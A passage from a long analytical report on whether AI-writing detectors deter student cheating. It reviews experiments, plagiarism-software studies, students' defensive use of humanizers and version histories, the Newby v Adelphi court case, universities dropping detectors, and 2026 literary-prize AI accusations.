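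Tabach then showed 251 judges pairs of texts, one from each group, and asked which text a human had written. They picked the warned writer's text 54.13% of the time. The 1,999 choices were not independent, because each judge made about eight and each text appeared in roughly a hundred pairs, so the sample is closer to 21 writers than to 1,999 judgements. If the choices had been independent, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 4,000 tries. One warned writer never messaged the chatbot, and judges picked that writer's two texts 72% and 76% of the time. Without that writer, the overall figure falls to about 52%.

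The design has other weaknesses. Tabach assigned people to the two groups alternately rather than at random, and left out those who dropped out part-way. More importantly, everyone was free to use the chatbot, the briefing included a short demonstration of it, and a high score had no consequences. With no penalty, the limit in the deterrence condition is zero, so the theory also predicts that this warning would deter nobody. The experiment suggests that mentioning a detector does not deter people by itself, but a student who could fail a course may react differently.

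In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), 63.5% of freelancers believed that clients could identify AI use most of the time just by looking at the work, yet 78.8% used AI. Since 81% of the clients in the study encouraged at least some AI use, most freelancers risked little if clients recognised it.

### Warning people and catching them

In *Information and Credible Sanctions in Curbing Online Cheating Among Undergraduates*, Dench and Joyce (2022) report a randomised trial they ran in 2019 in four finance, management and accounting classes at a large public university. Students did their homework in Excel, and the researchers hid an identifier in each student's software so that they could detect work pasted from a classmate's file. Telling students that instructors could detect copying had little effect. The researchers then emailed students who had cheated to say that they had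 been caught and were now on a watch list. Later cheating attempts fell by at least 65%.

Georgia Tech's *In Online Courses, Catching Cheaters May be More Effective Than Warning Them* reports that cheating in the finance and management courses fell by 80% to 90% in the following semesters, before the instructors had begun policing them. Dench takes this as a sign that the culture had changed. The effect was much smaller in accounting. *Deterring cheating in online assessment* (2022), a blog commentary on the trial, notes that fewer accounting students cheated to begin with, and that their first projects were due after the sanctions in the other courses, so they may already have heard about them.

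In their trial, Dench and Joyce could not detect answers copied from outside the class, confirm that students had read the first warning, or separate the effect of the email from that of gossip about it. A student who had been caught could also have retyped a classmate's answers instead of pasting them, which the identifier would presumably have missed.

The blog's explanation is that students treat a general warning as "cheap talk". A student who has heard many such warnings has no reason to think she is more likely to be caught until she gets an email naming her own offence.

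A department cannot easily send that email on the basis of an AI detector, because the evidence is weaker. The Excel identifier was strong evidence of copying, so almost all the messages went to people who had copied. Evidence of AI use is that strong only in special cases, such as the conference that caught reviewers using it. In the earlier example of a department with 300 AI essays among 1,000, a detector with a 10% false-positive rate would lead to emails to 240 students who had used AI and 70 who had not. The 240 would learn that the detector works, but the 70 would learn that honesty does not protect them and may care less about it afterwards, much as the fair contributors in Grechenig's game gave less once others had punished them. At a 1% false-positive rate, nearly all the emails would go to students who had used AI, which would make the comparison with the Excel trial much more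 reasonable.

Some warnings reduce cheating before anyone has been caught. *Cheating on Unproctored Online Exams* describes an online biology course whose software recorded when students left the test page to look at other material. It recorded 70% of students doing so, most of them on the majority of questions. Appeals to honesty and signed pledges made no difference, but the share fell to 15% when instructors warned that they had technology to detect cheating and threatened harsh penalties.

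In *Deterring Cheating in Online Environments*, Corrigan-Gibbs, Gupta and colleagues (2015) studied cheating in online exams taken by 632 students in India and in an online task with 2,378 paid workers. Between 26% and 34% of the students cheated when nobody intervened. An honour code had no significant effect, but a stern warning about the consequences roughly halved cheating.

These results may differ from Dench and Joyce's because the warnings were different. The ones that worked stated a punishment at the moment students were tempted, for an offence they could easily imagine a computer detecting. The biology result needs some caution, because exam scores did not change when recorded cheating fell. The study's explanation is that this kind of cheating may not help much, but students might also have switched to looking things up on their phones, which the exam software could not detect.

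### What plagiarism software did

The closest precedent for AI detectors in schools is plagiarism software, and studies disagree about how much it deters plagiarism. In *Is There an Effective Approach to Deterring Students from Plagiarizing*, Bilic-Zulle, Azman and Frkovic (2008) followed successive cohorts of medical students as their teachers introduced detection software together with penalties. Plagiarism fell from 21% to 2%. In a 2010 study at the University of Botswana, which Tabach also summarises, Batane warned students about Turnitin, and plagiarism fell only from 20.5% to 16.2%, with the largest drops among the worst cases.

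In *Does the adoption of plagiarism-detection software in higher education reduce plagiarism*, Youmans (2011) told a randomly chosen half of the 90 students in two psychology classes that Turnitin would scan their papers. The warned students copied as much as the others. In a second study he warned all 37 students, and 46% of their papers still contained at least 10% unoriginal writing. Times Higher Education's *Use of Turnitin software does not deter cheating, study finds* (2012) reports that four students in the two studies clearly broke the rules, all after being warned. One had run out of time, and the other three said they did not know how to use other people's work properly.

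Youmans had the only clearly randomised comparison of the three, although 90 students are too few to rule out a modest effect. Bilic-Zulle and colleagues found a large fall in plagiarism, but they compared different students in different years, and the penalties were introduced along with the software. The economist Thomas Dee warned Inside Higher Ed that this kind of evidence can show an effect where none exists, because teachers who adopt Turnitin early may be those with the worst plagiarism, and late adopters those with the least. Universities may also introduce the software as part of a wider crackdown.

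In a randomised trial, Dee and Brian Jacob gave students a short online tutorial on avoiding plagiarism, and it reduced plagiarism. According to J-PAL's *Student Plagiarism and Rational Ignorance in the United States*, a follow-up survey suggests that this was because students knew more about the rules, not because they were more afraid of punishment.

Confusion about the rules may matter even more with AI. Buschmann (2025), in *AIDetection*, describes a university writing class that allowed AI as long as students acknowledged it, but most didn't. Buschmann wrote a program that looks for a mixture of straight and curly quotation marks, which pasting text from a chatbot can produce. After the second essay, students had to judge a series of scenarios and were then told the right answers. They could also admit to unacknowledged AI use without losing marks. Every student the program had flagged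 for unacknowledged use had used AI. Many had assumed that tools such as Grammarly did not count.

Buschmann reports that students acknowledged their AI use correctly in later essays, but gives no figures and had no comparison group. The students also learned the rules at the same time as they learned that their teacher could tell when they used AI. Disclosure improved, but nothing in the account suggests that students used AI less.

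Even the better results for plagiarism software are a poor guide to AI detectors. A student who hears that Turnitin will scan her essay knows not to copy other people's text, and if she writes her own sentences she is almost certainly safe. The warned writers in Tabach's study had no such guidance. Few people know what a detector counts as AI-sounding text, so even an honest student cannot check her own prose for it.

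Evading detection is also easier with AI text than with copied text. To get copied text past Turnitin, a student had to reword it herself, but a humanizer rewrites a whole AI essay without her having to read it.

### Asking, blocking and monitoring

Researchers who pay people to complete tasks online have a similar problem to teachers, and they can run experiments more easily. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) asked 720 workers on the research platform Prolific to summarise a medical abstract. They randomly assigned the workers to nine groups, varying what the instructions said about AI and how hard it was to paste text into a chatbot. A classifier then estimated how many summaries were AI-made.

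| Instruction | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Asked to write in their own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Told not to use AI, and that researchers would monitor it | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Disabling copy and paste did little by itself to reduce AI use. Use fell by nearly half only when the researchers combined an obstacle with a direct ban and a threat of monitoring. The ban and threat alone, which most resemble a teacher's warning, reduced estimated use by less than four percentage points. With about 80 workers in each group, each estimate is uncertain by roughly six percentage points either way, so small differences between groups mean little. Workers who already knew that researchers were studying ChatGPT use on such platforms were no less likely to use it.

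With no obstacle in place, 15.8% of workers who received no instruction about AI said afterwards that they had used it, against 3.0% of those the researchers had told not to use it and threatened to monitor. Admitted use was four-fifths lower in the second group, while the classifier's estimate was about an eighth lower. Veselovsky and colleagues caution that strict measures may make people less willing to admit using AI. A school that announces a detector and then surveys its students could therefore see reported AI use drop sharply while actual use hardly changes.

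The ban may also have made the summaries written without AI worse. Among summaries that the classifier judged human, those by workers who had received the direct ban kept 6.2% fewer of the abstract's key terms.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones on two platforms. The consent form told everyone that the researchers would record what they typed and where they clicked. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 83.7% of participants in the basic version still appeared to use AI, compared with 8% on Prolific. The researchers inferred AI use mainly from people copying the questions and pasting in long answers, and they paid everyone regardless of what they found.

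On Prolific, Xu and Malkin also asked one group to promise not to use AI. Suspected use fell from 8% to zero, but in groups of 50 that is only four people, well within chance. On Mechanical Turk they disabled copy and paste instead, and estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI. That figure is not strictly comparable with the 83.7%, because the block also removed the researchers' main evidence of AI use. About 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to one about data policy. Nearly 14% left no keystroke record, probably because they had switched off the script that blocked copy and paste. When chatbots became harder to use, people who had relied on them did not necessarily start writing thoughtful answers.

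In the registered trial *Detecting AI-Generated Text in Online Survey Responses*, Buschmann (2026) planned to have about 450 people write the ending of a short story in January 2026. Participants would first be told that they could use AI, that they could not, or nothing about it. The registry lists no results. No group is warned about detection, so the trial would measure the effect of a rule.

### Schools that switched detectors off

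Universities have created many opportunities for a better test by dropping AI detectors. Besides Vanderbilt, the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa disabled Turnitin's AI detector in 2023, and the University of Waterloo in Canada did so in September 2025. Washington State University cancelled its contract in February 2026. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, Davis (2026) told instructors that the decision matched bans at Berkeley, Colorado State and other universities. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* covers 55 institutional policy documents, of which 23 take a position on detectors. Sixteen of those avoid or ban them, and only one, from United Arab Emirates University, requires staff to use them.

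None of these universities appears to have published a comparison of AI use before and after the change. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) attributes the decision to the tools' unreliability and their bias against students whose first language is not English. These are reasons to worry about false accusations, but they don't show whether the detector had deterred anyone from using AI.

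A study of whether the threat of detection reduces AI use would not be hard to design. A university that drops its detector loses its usual way of estimating AI use, but researchers could run the same accurate detector over anonymised essays from before and after the change, without reporting any student. They would need to do the same at similar universities that kept their detectors, because AI use is changing everywhere. Dee's objections would still apply if the universities that dropped detectors differed from the others, for example by redesigning their assignments at the same time.

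Without such studies, people tend to rely on trends. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026), a guest post by the founder of an education technology company, cites a survey by the UK's Higher Education Policy Institute. In 2026, 94% of UK undergraduates said they used generative AI for assessed work. The share who put AI-generated text straight into their submissions had risen from 3% in 2024 to 12%.

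The survey can't show that detection has failed. The 94% includes uses that universities allow, and only 4 of the 55 policy documents prohibit AI by default. Some of the rise to 12% may be because respondents became more willing to admit to AI use as it became normal. Some universities were also switching off their detectors during the same period.

Chatbots also improved between 2024 and 2026, which made cheating more rewarding. In the earlier example, where the deterrence limit was 75 and gains ran evenly from 0 to 100, a quarter of students cheated. If better chatbots raise the top of that range to 150, half of them cheat, even with the same detector and penalty. The threat still deters the other half, nearly all of whom would gain by cheating if the university dropped it.

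## How have students responded to the risk of a false accusation?

Some students who write their own essays try to protect themselves from false accusations by simplifying their wording, testing drafts on free detectors, putting their work through a humanizer or saving proof of how they wrote it. Some start using AI tools after being falsely accused. Most of the evidence comes from students' own accounts, often passed on by their teachers, so it shows that honest students do these things but not how many do.

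### Changing the prose

A writer for Techdirt (2026), a technology news site, describes a child whose school laptop came with an AI checker. The checker rated the child's essay on a Kurt Vonnegut story as 18% AI-written. The child spent an afternoon deleting words and testing sentences one at a time, and found that replacing "devoid" with "without" lowered the score to zero.

The same article quotes an essay that Dadland Maye, a writing instructor, published in the *Chronicle of Higher Education* in 2026. One of Maye's students at the City University of New York (CUNY) spent hours rephrasing sentences that detectors had flagged, although the student had written every word. Maye says that many CUNY students work 20 to 40 hours a week, so they can't easily spare that time.

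Simpler wording doesn't reliably help. It worked on the child's checker, but the detectors Liang and colleagues tested in 2023 flagged plainer essays far more often. A student rarely knows which kind of detector her teacher uses, so she often has to rely on rumour. Another of Maye's students had heard that em dashes trigger detectors.

Teachers can push students towards plainer prose even without detection software. In *Writing Under Surveillance*, milwrite describes a CUNY instructor who thought a student's paper was too polished to match the student's spoken English. The student denied using a chatbot but admitted editing with Grammarly, a writing assistant. The instructor accepted the paper but warned the student not to use Grammarly, or a thesaurus, again.

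### Testing drafts before the teacher does

The student who had heard about em dashes began running her own writing through AI tools to see how they would rate it. But students often can't check their work on the detector their instructor uses. Davis pointed out to instructors at Washington State University that Turnitin shows its AI score to the instructor but not the student, so a student can't raise a problem before the instructor sees it.

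Testing a draft on a different detector from the one that will check it can mislead a student. An honest student may rewrite an essay that was never at risk because a free tool flags nearly everything, or be falsely reassured by a tool that flags almost nothing. Testing on several tools makes a false alarm more likely, because their errors only partly overlap.

Much of this effort may guard against a risk that is now small. Reagle, in *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, ran Pangram on 278 reading responses that students in a communication course had written before ChatGPT came out. Pangram classed all of them as human, so its false-positive rate for this kind of writing is probably below about 1.1%. The large audits give a tighter bound, but they relied heavily on published prose rather than ordinary coursework. The result doesn't extend to the free checkers that students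 and some teachers use.

### Humanizers on honest work

Companies sell students both detectors and humanizers. According to The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), Grammarly's app can write text from scratch, humanize it, and replace phrases that might set off a detector. The company tells students to cite each use of AI. It also runs advertisements, such as a TikTok post inviting users to "Spot AI phrasing and choose edits that feel true to you."

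The Star reads such advertisements as hints that students can pass off AI prose as their own. A student who wrote her own essay and fears a false flag could equally read them as an offer of protection, and Grammarly's sales figures would not distinguish between the two kinds of customer. Grammarly's head of education estimates that cheating makes up about 10% of students' AI use, but she works for the company, and her estimate doesn't count defensive use separately.

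Detector companies have responded by looking for humanized text as well. Turnitin, for example, has extended its detector to text that a humanizer has altered. Developers whose detector is a trained classifier can do this with the same training method. They run AI text through many humanizers, label the results as AI-made and train the classifier on them, so that it also learns the patterns humanizers leave. Davis describes the contest as a game of cat and mouse in which detectors have had mixed success.

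When such retraining works, it strengthens deterrence but puts honest users at greater risk. In the earlier example, the penalty is 100 and the detector flags 80% of AI essays and 5% of honest ones. A humanizer that costs 2 cuts those risks to 30% and 1%. Suppose the vendor then retrains its detector, which now flags 70% of all humanized essays, whoever wrote the draft.

| | No humanizer | Humanizer, before retraining | Humanizer, after retraining |
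|---|---|---|---|
| Student uses AI and gains 50 | 50 − 80 = −30 | 50 − 30 − 2 = 18 | 50 − 70 − 2 = −22 |
| Student is honest | −5 | −1 − 2 = −3 | −70 − 2 = −72 |

Retraining the detector gives the would-be cheat a reason to be honest again, and the deterrence limit goes back up from 29 to 67. But an honest student who keeps using the humanizer now loses 72, compared with 5 if she leaves her essay alone. The 72 is a worst case, because a real detector might still tell some humanized honest drafts from humanized AI drafts, though not reliably if the humanizer had replaced most of the student's wording.

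Detector vendors can retrain their software at any time, so a student who uses a humanizer to avoid a false flag may not learn that it now makes a flag more likely until she is flagged. She will also look worse than other flagged students if her teacher learns that she used one, because the teacher will assume she had something to hide. She can explain that she was afraid of a false flag, but a student who had cheated would say the same.

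### Keeping a record

Students can instead save process evidence, meaning drafts, version histories, notes or recordings that show how they produced their work. The CUNY student whom milwrite describes offered the instructor a Google Docs version history, tracked changes from Word and a replay of the typing, made with a tool called Draftback. Unlike a detector score, this evidence bears directly on who wrote the essay. Students also don't have to change their prose to collect it, and word processors save much of it automatically.

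Teachers don't always accept a document's version history as proof that a student wrote it. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* quotes a Reddit user whose teacher still did not believe them after seeing the version history. The teacher may have had reason for doubt. In *I'm still not using AI detection software, however*, Krause (2025) quotes an instructor whose student presented a document history that showed him typing the work. The student later admitted to using AI, and the instructor could not tell whether he had retyped the text himself or used an autotyper, a program that enters finished text as if someone were typing it.

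As such programs spread, even an honest student's typing history becomes weaker evidence. A student who fears an accusation then needs more evidence, such as notes, early outlines and sources she can discuss. milwrite describes the student coming to treat writing as a ledger to preserve and defend.

### Does detection push students towards AI?

Techdirt argues from Maye's classroom stories that detectors lead students who never used AI to start using it. Besides the student who had heard about em dashes, Maye describes a strong writer who had moved to a new college where nobody knew her work. She asked Google's Gemini what makes instructors suspicious, then began using it to supplement her courses and explain difficult material. She told Maye that she felt she was cheating. A third student had been wrongly accused in another course, where the paper went ungraded, and responded by taking out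 several AI subscriptions, studying how detectors work and deciding not to tell other professors.

These stories are credible, and they fit the theory that an honest student will do more to protect herself the higher she believes her risk to be. A false accusation raises a student's estimate of the risk, and often the penalty she would face, because a second finding is usually punished more severely than a first. It makes sense that the student who had already faced an accusation took the strongest precautions.

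The passages Techdirt quotes support a narrower claim than the one it makes. None of the three students in them hands in AI-written prose. They use AI to test their work, to learn what looks suspicious and, in one case, to study. Detection may well have led them to AI tools, but it hasn't been shown to produce more AI-written essays, which detectors are supposed to prevent.

We also don't know what the three would have done without detectors. In the UK survey that Do cites, nearly all undergraduates already used generative AI for assessed work. When use is that common, few students are left who could start using AI because of detectors, and most of those who started out of fear would probably have done so anyway. Detection could have a larger effect on how students use AI and whether they admit to it. Maye's third student kept quiet because professors might think less of the student, and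 Maye says that students who meet a different AI policy in nearly every course learn not to mention the subject.

The closest thing to a count is the Reddit study, which used GPT-4 to label 3,789 posts about AI in education from five communities in 2023 and 2024. Detectors came up in 31.9% of the posts from student communities and 20.4% of those from a teachers' community. The student figure is based on only 204 posts, so sampling error alone is more than six percentage points either way.

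The larger problem is that the researchers' search terms included "AI detector", "Turnitin AI" and "AI cheating", which made posts about detection more likely to enter the sample. People also post more readily about a grievance than about an uneventful school term. The 31.9% therefore describes what students who post about AI at school talk about, not the share of students who fear detectors, still less the share who have changed their behaviour.

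Nobody seems to have estimated how common defensive use is. The UK survey counts students who use AI, but not how many do so for protection. Turnitin (2026) reports that about 15% of essays submitted since October 2025 have been more than 80% AI-written, up from an average of 3% when it launched its detector in April 2023. Some of the rise may come from a better detector, since the two figures come from different versions. False positives can't explain much of it, because at the 1–2% rate that Davis attributes to the company, they would add at most two percentage points. But we can't tell from these figures whether any of those students began using AI out of fear.

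### Suspicion on both sides

In the Reddit study, 76.6% of posts that mentioned detectors expressed a negative emotion such as fear or anger, compared with 63.4% of other posts. The gap was 19 percentage points in the student communities and 10 among teachers. One student, whose assignment Turnitin had scored as 96% AI, was scared that it would happen again. The comparison can't establish the researchers' conclusion that detectors cause emotional harm, because people who have just been accused have reason both to mention detectors and to be upset. The larger gap among students does suggest that detectors are a more upsetting subject for them than for teachers.

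Students have also used AI detectors on their professors' writing. *What's Really Fueling Higher Ed's AI "Witch Hunt"?* (Palmer, 2026) describes how the student newspaper at Berkeley scanned an opinion piece by the mathematician Zvezdelina Stankova about her students' weak mathematics. The detector, Pangram, rated it 33% AI-generated. Stankova said the article had taken several hundred hours of human work and that she had used AI only to help edit it. Dartmouth College's provost, Santiago Schnell, resigned in October 2026 after the news site Semafor and the student newspaper reported that a detector had flagged some of his published writing. Schnell admitted to using a chatbot to help him write, but said it had not replaced his own research or judgement.

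Neither is a clear false positive, since both academics had used some AI. The cases show how hard it is to recover from a flag when readers disagree about how much AI help is acceptable. Palmer reports that this disagreement discourages many academics from disclosing their AI use, and that those who admit it only after a flag face accusations of dishonesty.

Maye tried to rebuild trust by no longer requiring students to disclose every use of AI. They could use it for research and outlining, but had to draft the work themselves. Students then came up after class to ask how to prompt a chatbot without copying from it, or how to tell when a summary had departed from its source. Techdirt presents this as what happens when a school lifts surveillance. But Maye describes a change to disclosure rules, and he changed his teaching at the same time.

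### The Newby case

Some accused students go to court. Orion Newby started at Adelphi University in New York State in August 2024, on a support programme for autistic students. That November he handed in a history essay that a tutor from the programme had helped him with. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it zero. Turnitin had scored the essay as 100% AI-generated, according to the judgment in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026). Newsday reported that the university also considered the essay "too advanced" for a first-year student.

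When Oelze and Newby met on 20 November, Newby denied using AI. Oelze reported him to the university the same day. Oelze wrote that Newby had admitted using Grammarly, while Newby's petition says he denied using it to write the essay. Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, and sent in the results, which gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written.

In December, the university's academic integrity officer, Michael Lacombe, found Newby responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. Oelze then emailed Newby that he had expected the integrity office to make up its own mind, but that its system seemed to hold students responsible by default unless they objected again. Newby appealed, and Lacombe rejected the appeal two days later. The penalty was light, but CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*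 reports that his parents hired a lawyer when they learned that a second offence could mean expulsion.

Newby sued in July 2025, asking the court to annul the finding, clear his record and order Adelphi to refund tuition and fees. In New York, a court reviewing a private university's discipline considers only whether the university acted without a sound basis in reason or failed to substantially follow its own rules. On 28 January 2026, Judge Randy Sue Marber decided that Adelphi had done both.

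Marber held that Oelze's email undermined the accusation on which everything else depended. Marber also found that the university had failed to consider the two favourable detector results and had given Newby no chance to bring an adviser, although its student code promised one. Lacombe had decided the appeal against his own ruling, which made the right to appeal meaningless. The email is arguably the weakest of these grounds, because in it Oelze expressed surprise at the procedure rather than a belief that Newby had written the essay. Marber cancelled the sanction and ordered Adelphi to expunge the record, but did not order a refund.

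Marber made no finding that Newby did not use AI, although CBS News reported one, and did not rule on whether Turnitin's detector is accurate. Lawyers advising universities have read the case as one about procedure. LCW's *Court rules that university must expunge record* concludes that someone uninvolved in the original decision should hear an appeal, which a university could arrange while keeping its detector.

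The ruling may still encourage worried families to scan essays before submission and save clean results. Marber faulted Adelphi for ignoring Newby's own detector scores, so at least one court expected a university to consider such evidence. The scores were weak evidence, since three detectors had given one essay 0%, 0% and 100%, and free tools often miss AI text. Other courts also need not follow a trial-level decision.

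### Why universities drop detectors

Other universities besides Vanderbilt also turned away from Turnitin's detector. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) quotes Yale's teaching centre, which does not endorse detection software and has disabled Turnitin's. It also quotes Cornell, which thinks detection is unlikely to be a workable solution. The University of Wisconsin–Madison decided against buying a detector for the whole campus.

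Davis gave instructors at Washington State several reasons for the cancellation. Turnitin scanned 148,547 assessments there in the autumn term of 2024, so a 1% false-positive rate would mean about 1,485 false flags. That figure, like Vanderbilt's estimate of 750, is an upper limit. The hearing boards also reported growing distress and anger among students who said their instructors had wrongly accused them.

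The boards' records are more informative than the estimate. Between 2023 and 2025, 33% of their cases about AI use ended with a finding of "not responsible" because the instructor's only evidence was a detector result. This figure is measured, but it reflects the behaviour of instructors more than of students. It does not mean that a third of accused students were innocent, since a board can't tell from a score alone. It also excludes students who accepted a penalty without a hearing, and Davis does not give their number.

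Some universities are leaving Turnitin for reasons other than its AI detector. Capilano University in Canada, which never switched the detector on, was reviewing its software because of budget cuts, according to its *Turnitin access ends April 30th* (2026). The page also cites privacy, equity and doubts about how well Turnitin works now that students have generative AI. The University of Southampton in England will leave when its contract ends after the 2026–27 academic year. It objected to proposed terms that would have let the company train AI services on students' work, according to Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026). Turnitin denies the accusations.

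Other institutions are paying for more detection. Local News Matters (2025) found in California State University's records that the system spent an extra $163,000 on Turnitin's detector in 2025, part of a total Turnitin bill of over $1.1 million. Sharkey (2026), in *AI Detectors in College Classrooms*, reports from experience that colleges are increasingly connecting Turnitin and Pangram to Canvas, where students submit their work. Pangram then scans every submission automatically. Students at those colleges face a more accurate detector than most earlier students did, but it checks far more of their work.

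### Is a score only the start of a conversation?

Detector companies and many teachers reply that a score should never decide a case, but should lead the teacher to look more closely and talk to the student. The Reddit study notes that vendors' own guidance advises against treating a score as the main or only evidence. Instructors at Washington State made the same argument in WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, after the university dropped the detector. They pointed out that the university had already banned cases based on a score alone. Some of them had compared an essay with the student's earlier writing when it received a high score. They also asked how the university had measured students' distress and whether the complaints were representative.

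A follow-up conversation can make accusations much more accurate if it distinguishes honest students from AI users. In the earlier example of 1,000 essays, a detector with a 10% false-positive rate flags 240 AI users and 70 honest students. Suppose the teacher talks to all of them, then clears nine in ten of the honest students and one in ten of the AI users. That leaves 216 AI users and 7 honest students accused, so the share of accusations that are right rises from 77% to 97%. If she relies on nervousness or hunches and clears half of each group, the share stays at 77%.

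Washington State's records show that a third of the boards' decisions on AI involved cases that instructors had brought on a score alone, even though a ban on doing so was in force. The boards dismissed those cases, but only after the students had gone through a hearing. At Adelphi, Oelze held the conversation and filed his report on the same day, and the report then counted as a finding. In *Moral Lessons From the Demoralized*, Collins (2026) criticizes a recent Atlantic article about professors becoming judge and jury for not examining how good their evidence is.

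Switching off detectors doesn't end false accusations, because teachers still have suspicions. Davis told instructors not to treat suspicion as proof, because even people who are expert at spotting AI text wrongly suspect 4% or more of human work, a higher rate than Turnitin claims. The CUNY instructor who thought a student's paper too polished didn't need a detector score to accuse the student. David Mingay, a lecturer who regularly refers students for suspected cheating, was wrongly accused of AI plagiarism. In *After being falsely branded an AI plagiarist, how can I accuse students?*, Mingay (2026) wonders whether to stop trying to recognise AI text by eye and set assignments that AI can't help with.

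A university that makes no checks for AI use faces a different problem. AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) describes chatbots that can produce credible answers to almost any written assignment within seconds. In November 2026, England's higher education regulator and Advance HE, a charity that works with universities, published research drawing on the views of 244 staff and 91 students from at least 127 institutions. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, quotes its finding that many unsupervised assessments "can be completed to a high standard using AI tools", with little engagement from the student. This finding reflects participants' judgements, not a measured rate of cheating, but in the situation they describe, honest students compete for marks against work that took others a few minutes.

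Detectors may also produce confessions that teachers could not get otherwise. In Krause's account, the student with the typing history admitted using AI only when he realised that he would get no credit and that the college would run his writing through detection software if he appealed. An honest student in his position might have welcomed the scan if she trusted the detector. But if she had read that detectors flagged most essays by foreign students in the 2023 tests, she might also have given up the appeal.

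Davis advised instructors to redesign assessments so that some parts are secure against AI. Several replied that this would work for courses that can move writing into the classroom, but not for online courses or programmes built around long written work. Those instructors had lost the detector in the middle of a term, and they asked the university what it would offer instead. The Faculty Senate replied that its AI council and teaching academy were discussing the question.

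## What happened when publishers and literary prizes began scanning manuscripts?

Anyone can paste a published story into a detector and post the result, whereas a student's essay usually stays between her and the university. Several of the literary accusations of 2026 began when readers or journalists scanned a winning story and posted the result. A prize that had scanned nothing then had to decide what a flag for AI writing meant. In November, a publisher's own scan led an agent to withdraw a novel.

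### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The Commonwealth Foundation runs an annual competition for unpublished stories, with free entry and anonymous judging. In May 2026 the British literary magazine Granta published the five regional winners, chosen from 7,806 entries. The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, a little-known writer from Trinidad.

Some readers disliked the story so much that they suspected AI had written it. Ilo, in *Everyone is an AI Cop Now*, recalls a critic's post of 17 May and replies to it that complained of tedious metaphors and called the story AI-generated. According to Literary Hub, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI, ran the story through the detector Pangram on a hunch, and Pangram labelled it entirely AI-generated. People then scanned the other winning stories. *The ‘Granta’ AI Fiction Scandal Changes Everything* (2026),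 by the journalist Vauhini Vara in The Atlantic, reports that Pangram flagged all of a story by John Edward DeMicoli of Malta and part of one by Sharon Aruparayil of India.

All the shortlisted writers had told the Foundation that they used no AI, and the winners confirmed it when the Foundation asked again. Aruparayil told Vara that she had used no AI at any stage and had saved time-stamped drafts, but she declined to share them. Nazir and DeMicoli had not commented publicly when Vara's article appeared.

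In *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026), a pair of statements from May, the Commonwealth Foundation's director-general, Razmi Farook, said the prize does not use detectors because they make mistakes and because uploading unpublished fiction to them raises problems of consent and ownership. Until something better exists, Farook said, the prize must work on "the principle of trust". The concern about unpublished work is a good reason not to scan entries during judging, but it had less force once the winning stories were on Granta's website, where anyone could scan them.

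Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing, said that the magazine had asked the chatbot Claude about Nazir's story, and that its answer concluded a human had almost certainly not produced the story unaided. The Verge Today (2026) criticised Granta for treating a chatbot as a detector. Chatbots vary enormously in how well they detect AI writing, so the answer's value depends on which version Granta asked. Rausing said that the truth might never come out.

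The Foundation finished its review and said it was satisfied that Nazir had used no AI. Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) reports that he won the overall prize at the end of June. Granta, which had published the regional winners since 2012, will no longer publish them.

Vara noticed that writers now answered such suspicions differently. In earlier cases they had quickly conceded that AI was involved. One writer admitted using at least five AI products as a "collaborative editor" after suspicions about a *New York Times* column. The novelist who wrote the horror book *Shy Girl* said that an editor she had hired for an earlier, self-published version had used AI, and her publisher, Hachette, dropped the book in Britain and the United States. After that, accused writers could see that they might lose a book by admitting AI was involved, even if someone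 else had used it. A guilty writer then has as much reason to deny it as an innocent one, so prize organisers can learn very little from a denial.

### Jerry Falade's novel

Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry at Southern Methodist University, wrote the crime novel *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) describes an auction among fourteen bidders that ended in a two-book deal with Minotaur, part of Macmillan, reportedly worth $2.4 million. On 29 July his agency, Europa Content, withdrew the manuscript.

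Falade's agent, Marc Gerald, said the agency had asked Falade about AI while offering the novel to publishers and could no longer substantiate his answers. The agency indicated that parts of his account had changed, but Gerald did not accuse him of having a machine write the book. Falade said the story, characters, humour and voice were his, and that he had time-stamped drafts, written notes and dated WhatsApp messages to show how the book developed.

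It isn't publicly known whether or how Falade used AI. According to SmarterArticles, the deal collapsed anyway because US copyright law does not protect machine-made material without sufficient human authorship. A publisher that pays millions for a novel is buying the exclusive right to sell it, so it loses money if part of the text turns out to be unprotected. It can therefore have good reason to walk away from a book that is probably human-written.

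### The Caine Prize

Brittle Paper's *Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza on Weathering the AI Controversy* (2026) reports that Kundizeza, a Zimbabwean writer, won the £10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing on 6 October. His story, "The Blue Fighter", which had first appeared in *The Shallow Tales Review*, is about a civil servant who quits his job and becomes obsessed with buying exotic fish while his family sinks into debt during Zimbabwe's hyperinflation.

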